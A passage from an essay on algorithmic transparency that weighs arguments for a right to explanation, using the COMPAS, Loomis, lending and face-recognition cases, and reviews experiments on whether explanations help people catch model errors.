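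Both sides had their figures right. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a score generally can't be equal for both on every measure. Suppose that, for both races, a score flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. Of 1,000 Black defendants, about 514 reoffend. The score flags 308 of them, along with 206 people who don't reoffend, or 42 percent of those who don't. Of 1,000 white defendants, 394 reoffend, and the score wrongly flags 158 people, or 26 percent of those who don't reoffend.

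COMPAS may still be unfair, especially since arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. But the dispute was about what fairness requires, and publishing the formula would not have settled it. The journalists also found the gap by comparing scores with outcomes, without the formula.

Secrecy did make another of ProPublica's findings harder to check. Using regression, ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to be flagged than white defendants with similar ages and records. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from the same county's data. They found that scores fall quickly with age among young adults and more slowly later, although the company's documentation describes a linear relationship. Age is correlated with race in Broward County, so a regression that models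 age incorrectly can make an effect of age look like an effect of race.

Rudin and her co-authors accuse ProPublica of assuming that COMPAS scores change with age in a straight line. ProPublica's regression actually used three age bands, but these are crude too, since they treat a defendant of 26 and one of 44 as the same age. Rudin's team's own reconstruction of the formula is a conjecture that only the company could confirm. If the formula were public, neither team would have had to guess. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) treats COMPAS as an argument against secrecy even though it considers ProPublica's findings unproven. It objects that defendants can't check whether the company calculated their scores from correct information, and that no independent party vouches for the scores.

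### Eric Loomis's challenge in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them for that. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation and imposed six years in prison and five of supervision.

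Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the company treated its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It noted that his report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, which he could check, and that the sentencing judge had seen no more of COMPAS than Loomis had. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

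The court let judges keep using COMPAS as long as the score isn't the determining factor. It also ordered that every report with a score carry four warnings: that the company has kept its weights secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders too high, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

These warnings are accurate but hard to act on. A judge who reads that the weights are secret still doesn't know how much to discount a score of 8. Loomis and the judge had the same information, but that doesn't help much because neither could check the calculation.

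Access to the answers may not be enough either. In 2017 the lawyer Rebecca Wexler wrote in The New York Times that New York's parole board had denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, whose COMPAS form contained a wrong answer. He found the mistake, but he couldn't show how much it had affected his score without knowing the weights. His case supports a right to explanations better than ProPublica's error rates do, but it doesn't call for a special explanation technique, since the company could have released the formula.

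### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) goes further than a right to explanations and argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models. She argues that post-hoc explanations make matters worse by encouraging people to accept models they can't follow.

Her main objection concerns accuracy. If a surrogate matched a model perfectly, the owner could replace the model with the surrogate. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong about the model's output in the other 10 percent of cases. Even when the two agree, they may use different inputs, as may have happened with the teenager's score of 500 on Chicago's list.

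Rudin's conclusion that explanations "must be wrong" is true of surrogates but not of all explanations. A Shapley value calculated on the real model can be exactly right, and so can a counterfactual explanation. The usual problem with these is that they leave things out, because the lender chooses the comparison group or which of several true statements to send.

The common defence of complex models is that they predict better. Rudin replies that this is often a myth when the data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age or past debts. Her best-known evidence is a rule list that fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

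- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The second term penalises length. If λ is 0.005, an extra rule must correct at least five predictions per 1,000 people to be included. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that, in tests on ProPublica's data, lists of this kind were right about 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS about 66.0 percent, a difference well within the variation between tests. Neither result is impressive, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55 percent of the time by ProPublica's counts.

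Credit data gave a similar result. In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and one won a prize although the rules called for a black box. She suspects this is common because many different models are usually about equally accurate when data are limited, and a large enough set of them is likely to include a simple one.

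An interpretable model is also easier to combine with other evidence. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current offence is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who saw the formula would know to consider the seriousness of the offence separately.

She adds that long questionnaires invite clerical errors. If a score uses 130 entries and staff get 1 percent of them wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain a mistake. This overstates the problem for COMPAS. Equivant said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the tool's 137 questions concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues examined links each reoffending score to 26 questions and two ages, which would put a mistake on about a quarter of the forms, still a worrying share when the score affects someone's freedom.

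Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which anyone who uses a black box must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists, so the stricter version would amount to a near-total ban. It would also reopen the dispute between Upstart and its monitor over how much accuracy a lender must give up before two models stop counting as equal. Rudin's milder alternative, requiring companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task, seems more workable because it would at least force companies to build an interpretable model.

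Either rule would affect the three uses differently. PredPol's formula was already interpretable. Many lenders could probably switch to simpler models, and SCHUFA's new 12-criteria score is a step in that direction. For face recognition, Rudin offers only early work on networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow species. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but naming a bird species is far easier than telling apart millions of human faces. Under her rule, the police could therefore keep their black-box models until someone builds an interpretable model that matches faces as well.

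An interpretable model can have the same fault that made COMPAS notorious. The CORELS lists wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones. Rudin and colleagues found that even a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. They conclude that people should stop arguing about definitions of fairness and demand transparency first, since they can at least debate a model they can see. Their argument is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it can't also claim that seeing the model is enough to expose the harm.

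### Would explanations have exposed the failures?

The argument for explanations depends on the assumptions that opacity hid the harm and that an explanation would have revealed it. The table shows whether each assumption holds in the main cases.

| Case | What kept the problem out of sight | Would an explanation of the model have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| PredPol | Predictions and patrol records were secret, but the formula was public | No, that took a census map and later crime reports |
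| Chicago's list | The police withheld the scores and the method | Partly, since people could have spotted acquittals and old data |
| Border Patrol stops | Drivers didn't know about the flag | For some drivers, if anyone had told them about it |
| Apple Card | The bank didn't give customers its reasons | It would have answered their questions, but not whether women got worse terms |
| Upstart | Outsiders had no approval rates by race | No |
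| Earnest | The company allegedly never tested its scorecard and gave false reasons | It would have shown the use of college default rates, but not their racial effect |
| CK's phone contract | The credit agency wouldn't say how it had used her data | Probably |
| UK police database | The test results stayed unpublished | No, error rates did |
| Robert Williams | The detective left weaknesses out of the warrant request | No, but facts about the search would have |
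| COMPAS | The company kept its weights secret | Not the racial gap, but possibly errors in individual scores |

Somebody withheld information in every case, so the complaint about secrecy is well founded. But they often withheld the outcomes, the test results or the existence of the system. Explanations help most when one person's data were wrong or a single rule was objectionable, and least when the harm was a difference between groups.

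This tally may understate how useful explanations are. People found most of these failures by other means, but faults that only an explanation could reveal may still be undiscovered, because companies so seldom provide one. These failures are weak evidence that explanations help find errors, but they don't show that explanations are useless for that purpose.

### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

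The moral version of the argument doesn't depend on how journalists or regulators found any failure. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the most developed account of it in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases the right less on respect in general than on an interest she calls "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Her example of someone without it is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of and so can neither obey the rules nor defend himself.

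She argues that this interest supports a right only if it is important and under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives would, and the burdens they impose are tolerable. She applies the right only to institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the credit market.

An explanation in her sense includes the rule and the reasons for it, and can be quite general. Her example is an Australian program that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who earned $13,000 in six months and nothing in the other six seemed to have earned $500 every fortnight, even when they were out of work and entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debts were wrong without needing an explanation of their own case. Advocates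 of explanations need successes like this, and this one came from a rule simple enough to state in one sentence.

For complex models, Vredenburgh would accept a simplified account of the rules, but Rudin would reject it as unreliable. They disagree less when the stakes are highest. Vredenburgh thinks the right to explanation prohibits an opaque system altogether if its decisions can do serious harm and people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules.

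The philosopher Seth Lazar argues from political legitimacy instead. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises his view that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. His argument applies better to the police than to a bank, and it bears directly on the Border Patrol's secret flags.

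*No right to an explanation*, in the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of either a particular bureaucratic decision or the system in general. Some critics accept Vredenburgh's interest in self-advocacy but doubt that it can support a right. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can have it checked. For some decisions, such as choosing the most promising researcher, nobody can write down the right criteria in advance, and an institution that sticks to criteria it can state and prove will choose less well. This objection has some force for hiring but less for consumer loans, where the aim is clear and simple models seem to predict repayment about as well as complex ones.

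### Who has to do the work

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy". A right to explanations leaves the people harmed by a bad system to find and fix it, which few can do, while the institution can say it has met its obligations. Many harms also fall on groups, and a person who sees only one decision can't detect them. Edwards and Veale preferred duties that apply before anyone complains, such as impact assessments and certification.

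Vredenburgh answers that people should have free experts, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. She describes Kyle Behm, who failed to get a series of low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. An advocate who heard from many people like Behm could also notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

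This would reduce the burden and help with group harms, but only where people know about a decision and complain. Borrowers who accepted an overpriced loan from Upstart or Earnest had no refusal to take to an advocate. A regulator with the lender's records would find these borrowers much faster.

### A rule that nobody can justify

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish models that people can't follow from models that people can follow but that make no obvious sense. An explanation solves only the first problem. People can judge "your debts are too high" as a reason for refusing credit because they already understand why debts matter. If the reason were the age of the applicant's car, US law would oblige the lender to disclose it. The applicant would then know the rule but have no way to tell whether car age is a sound predictor,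 an accident of the data or a proxy for something illegal.

As a remedy, Selbst and Barocas suggest that developers document how and why they built the model as they did. This would have been useful at Earnest, whose later model allegedly copied arbitrary decisions by the company's staff.

Defenders of explanations can accept most of this. Vredenburgh already requires institutions to give reasons for their rules, and she makes a similar point about employers who treat a bad credit score as a sign of untrustworthiness. But requiring such reasons makes the right to an explanation much more demanding. A lender can compute in a fraction of a second which inputs lowered a score, but showing that it is justified in using them takes research.

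### Meeting the same aims by other means

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is only one way to get what people want from it, and often not the best. They want grounds to trust a model's outputs, assurance that it doesn't discriminate, and a way to settle disagreements between the model and human experts. Good test results can justify trust in a model that nobody understands, and examining its data and outcomes can reveal discrimination.

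The cases strongly support her, since New York used a regression and the National Physical Laboratory used tests to answer questions about unequal treatment without explaining any model.

Her argument is weakest for individual mistakes. If tests show that a credit model is right about 95 percent of applicants, someone it refuses still needs to know whether they are among the other 5 percent, which they can't learn from the average. Rodríguez and CK both needed an account of their own data. Outside tests also require access, which companies and police forces have often refused. Since a law could compel them to provide either access or explanations, advocates of testing can't assume that their remedy is easier to obtain.

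### Systems that don't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues object in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that debates about AI ethics assume the systems work. Many don't, because the task is impossible, the engineering is poor or the seller has exaggerated. Asking for an explanation may even make a useless product look credible, since it suggests that its outputs have sound reasons behind them. The obvious remedy is to make sellers prove that a product works before anyone relies on it, as with other goods that can injure people.

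A good example is PredPol's burglary forecasts for Plainfield, about one in a thousand of which were correct. Rudin mentions another from California's 2018 wildfires, when Google displayed air quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter that described dangerously smoky air as ideal for outdoor activities. People noticed because other ratings disagreed and there was ash on their cars.

Testing whether the product works should come first, but it won't settle every case. COMPAS predicts somewhat better than chance, the British police software found nearly all the true matches in the laboratory, and Upstart's model may be good at predicting defaults. Whether such systems work well enough depends on their use. A score that is right two times out of three might be acceptable for offering someone drug treatment but not for keeping them in jail.

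### The case for prohibition

Some campaigners oppose explanation requirements because they want the systems gone. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, wanted the police to abandon PredPol and has warned that reforms such as transparency help surveillance programs survive. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger argued in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018) that rules on the use of face recognition would not contain it and that only a ban would.

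Campaigners worry that explanations could help keep a contested system in use, and the Loomis ruling shows why. Loomis complained that COMPAS was secret, and the court allowed its continued use provided that written warnings accompanied it. A police force might likewise answer every complaint with a list of factors without changing its practices.

Openness has often helped the opponents of these systems, as PredPol's published formula and Chicago's released scores did. Anyone campaigning for a ban needs evidence, and much of it comes from disclosure. A ban also has drawbacks, such as losing a quick way to look for an abducted child.

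The campaigners' deeper objection applies even to systems that make no mistakes, and explanations can't answer it. A government that wanted to identify everyone at a protest would find face recognition more useful if it were accurate. People who fear that use have no reason to be reassured by a clear explanation of how the software matched their faces.

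## Experiments on whether explanations reveal such failures

Judging in hindsight whether an explanation would have exposed a failure involves some guesswork. Researchers can test this directly by giving two groups of people a model with known faults, showing explanations to only one group, and comparing how many faults each group catches.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple sum, and it made the same predictions for both groups of participants. One group could see the sum, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while the other saw only the predictions.

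One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot the problem, but in the first experiment their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see it. The second experiment had the same result with prices closer to the US average. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth, except among people who also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

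Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The formula did help in one way, since people who saw a version with only two inputs were the best at predicting the model's estimate. They understood the model better but were still worse at catching its mistake. The warning that helped them was about the case rather than the model, much like the warnings about poor pictures in Detroit's settlement.

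Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They deliberately trained an interpretable model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made odd predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. After studying graphs of how each input affected the forecast, 42 people identified the model's weak regions 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Their own forecasts were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model's by 121. But everyone saw the graphs, so there was no group without them for comparison. Participants also practised on 16 examples with the right answers supplied, so the improvement could have come from that practice, or from already knowing that people cycle less in strong winds.

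*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested a type of model that first lists features a person can check, such as a bird's markings, and then classifies the picture from that list. In one of the two displays that showed the list, mistakes in the list had almost no effect on whether people accepted the classification. No list contained more than two mistakes, so people might have accepted the classification less often if there had been more.

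Explanations in ordinary prose can do harm when the AI's answer is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled items with or without an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning had less than half the odds of labelling the item correctly compared with unassisted raters. Raters who saw only the verdict also did somewhat worse than unassisted raters, but that difference could have been due to chance. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in AI reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. The flaws they found hardest to detect were omissions, which are also the usual problem with accurate explanations from lenders.

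Some results favour explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text, and found that they were more accurate with any of the three kinds of explanation tested than with the AI's answer alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. The comparison between studies with and without explanations is exploratory, because they may also have differed in other ways. The analysis also left out simple predictive models, the kind many lenders and courts use.

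### Loan and pretrial decisions

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen published two studies of how people use risk scores. In one, *Disparate Interactions*, online participants estimated the risk posed by real defendants awaiting trial. Participants who saw a risk score still made worse estimates than the score itself. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. A fair score could therefore lead to unfair decisions, and testing the score alone would not reveal this.

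Their second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score, including one with an explanation. Some presentations made people more accurate. But with all of them, people judged the score's accuracy poorly, did not rely on it more when it was right, and showed bias in how they responded to it.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan requests. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Explanations that showed how much each input counted, which is roughly what US lenders use to write their notices, did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactual explanations improved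 accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. The benefit came mainly when the AI was right, because people were then more willing to follow it. That would help a bank whose model is usually right, but it is weak evidence that counterfactual explanations help staff catch a wrongful refusal.

Cau and Spano also summarise earlier studies, which had mixed results. In a 2023 experiment on predicting incomes, showing people similar past cases helped when the AI was right, while showing them the weight of each input tended to make them follow the AI when it was wrong. In a study of reoffending, showing the contribution of each input helped people most if they already knew something about the subject. In an older experiment on detecting deception, telling people that the machine was very accurate helped them about as much as an explanation did.

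### Different methods, different reasons

Even an attentive reader needs the explanation to be right. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In one interviewee's example, a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

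Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement in several ways. Suppose one method lists the top four reasons for a refusal, in order, as debts, income, age of accounts and recent applications, and a second lists income, debts, age of accounts and savings. The lists share three of the four reasons, so their feature agreement is 0.75. Only the age of accounts has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0.25.

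Krishna and colleagues trained models on data about COMPAS defendants and German borrowers and applied six popular explanation methods to each. For a neural network that imitated COMPAS's risk ratings from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which had 20 inputs. When they showed conflicting explanations to data scientists and researchers, 86 percent of the responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that the respondent didn't know what to do.

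*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Companies would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Researchers have also shown that a company can manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide a model's discrimination.

### The commercial tools that lenders can buy

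The most useful test for lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), by the research organisation FinRegLab and academics at Stanford. The researchers built models from real US credit records and invited seven companies to explain them. Six took part in the work on refusals, including one that only suggested ways to get approved. The other five named four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals, the number typically listed on an adverse action notice. The researchers added free, open-source tools for comparison.

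Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so Blattner and colleagues devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for an applicant who closely resembled the refused person on the four named factors. If the model accepted that applicant, some other factor must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four factors, improving them where possible, and checked whether the model would approve the loan. The table shows the average results for the complex models, which had hundreds of inputs.

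| How the four factors were chosen | Lookalikes the model accepted (lower is better) | Refusals reversed by changing the factors (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, largest contributions to risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME, a surrogate fitted around one applicant | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The LIME tools did little better than random choice on the complex models, but much better on a simple regression. This supports the warning in the CFPB's withdrawn circular that reasons taken from a surrogate may be inaccurate. Some tools ranked factors by the size of their Shapley values and ignored whether they raised or lowered the risk, so they could list something in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. These tools did worse than those in the table's first row.

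For the complex models, two tools explaining the same refusal shared an average of only 0.7 of their four reasons. Tools in the best group, which used Shapley methods, shared 1.8 reasons. Some of the disagreement was about detail. For example, one tool might name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When Blattner and colleagues grouped similar factors, the best tools shared about 2.3 reasons. Two applicants with identical records could still get noticeably different notices from lenders that used the same model with different but equally good tools.

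The companies also looked for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, which US law doesn't require. For the simple regression, an average of eight changes reversed 80 percent of the refusals. For the two complex models, averages of 62 and 137 changes reversed only 36 and 27 percent. One tool reversed 98 percent for one of these models, but with 235 changes per applicant. These counts overstate what an applicant would have to do, since paying off one card can alter dozens of inputs at once. Even so, applicants will rarely learn how to get a loan from such a model by reading a notice with four separate factors.

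Some tools could also identify inputs that accounted for much of the gap between racial groups. But this did little to help reduce the gap, because removing a few of those inputs barely narrowed it and made the models less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models, similar in aim to the one Upstart's monitor ran, found much better compromises between narrowing the gap and preserving accuracy.

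These results come from models that were built for the study and had not gone through a bank's usual revisions. The credit bureau also insisted on disguising the names of some inputs, so the researchers could not test how lenders turn technical factors into phrases an applicant can read, or whether applicants understand the resulting notices.

### Explaining a face match

Some researchers explain face matches with heat maps, which colour the parts of a face that most affected the similarity score. One way to make a map is to cover a small patch of the photograph, recalculate the score, and repeat across the whole face. If covering the nose lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.70 and covering the mouth lowers it only to 0.79, the map shows the nose in a stronger colour.

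To test a map, researchers need to know what it should highlight. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) used software to alter one part of a face, such as the nose or eyebrows, so that the picture passed for a different person. They then checked whether each method's map highlighted the altered part. A map that does so shows where the network found a difference, but the test doesn't measure whether the map helps anyone reject a false match.

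A saliency map may not help much in spotting a false face match, because two strangers with similar noses can produce the same bright patch as two photographs of one man. It might still show that the network matched hats or backgrounds rather than faces.

Police forces say that trained people check every match, so the accuracy of those checks matters. David White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. The accuracy of a check by "a trained operator" can therefore vary widely with the training.

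The software's answer also influences the person checking it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how alike two faces were after telling some of them how a computer or a person had supposedly judged the pair. Hearing this judgment moved ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers could still tell matching pairs from different ones equally well, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match after hearing that it was one. The effect was the same whether the judgment was attributed to a computer or a person. Detroit's rule against telling witnesses about a match deals with this problem for line-ups, but the examiners who review a candidate list know that the software chose the faces on it.

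### Volunteers and working professionals

None of these experiments recruited loan officers, judges or police officers. Amarasinghe and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers mostly tested explanation methods on standard datasets and on users of sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Newer studies have only partly addressed this problem. Kruschel and colleagues selected people whose jobs involved business decisions, but had them forecast bicycle rentals for a bonus of up to £8.

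Experiments on volunteers could underestimate how useful explanations are. A loan officer knows what a normal application looks like and so might notice an odd reason in an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. But a loan officer with forty files may read an explanation less carefully than a volunteer with eight.

The few studies of professionals don't suggest that experience is enough protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared working tutors with online participants on decisions about teaching. Wrong suggestions from the AI led people to make wrong decisions. Written reasoning made this worse, while highlighting the relevant text had no clear effect. When given only written reasoning, tutors and online participants did not differ significantly in how often they went wrong. The passport officers, too, performed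 like students. Both jobs differ from lending and policing, so these results are at most weak evidence about those fields.

### What an audit of loans can detect

An audit of outcomes doesn't depend on anyone reading an explanation carefully. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by a US online lending platform that set interest rates automatically according to risk. If the platform estimated risk correctly, loans to every group should have earned about the same return.

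Loans to women returned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, against 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers apparently paid too little. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that can't explain the gaps, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups and their loans returned less.

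The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and sex to the model, which US law forbids, corrected the errors. The platform had guessed borrowers' race and sex from details such as their names, so the size of the gaps is less certain.

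Neither a regression like New York's nor an explanation of one woman's interest rate would reliably reveal this bias, because neither uses data on later repayments.

The audit can miss failures too. Refused applicants have no repayments to examine, so a test based on profits can't show whether the lender should have approved them. The audit also measures only averages, so it would not find a stranger's unpaid loan in one refused applicant's file. An accurate notice that named the loan would give the applicant a chance to dispute it.
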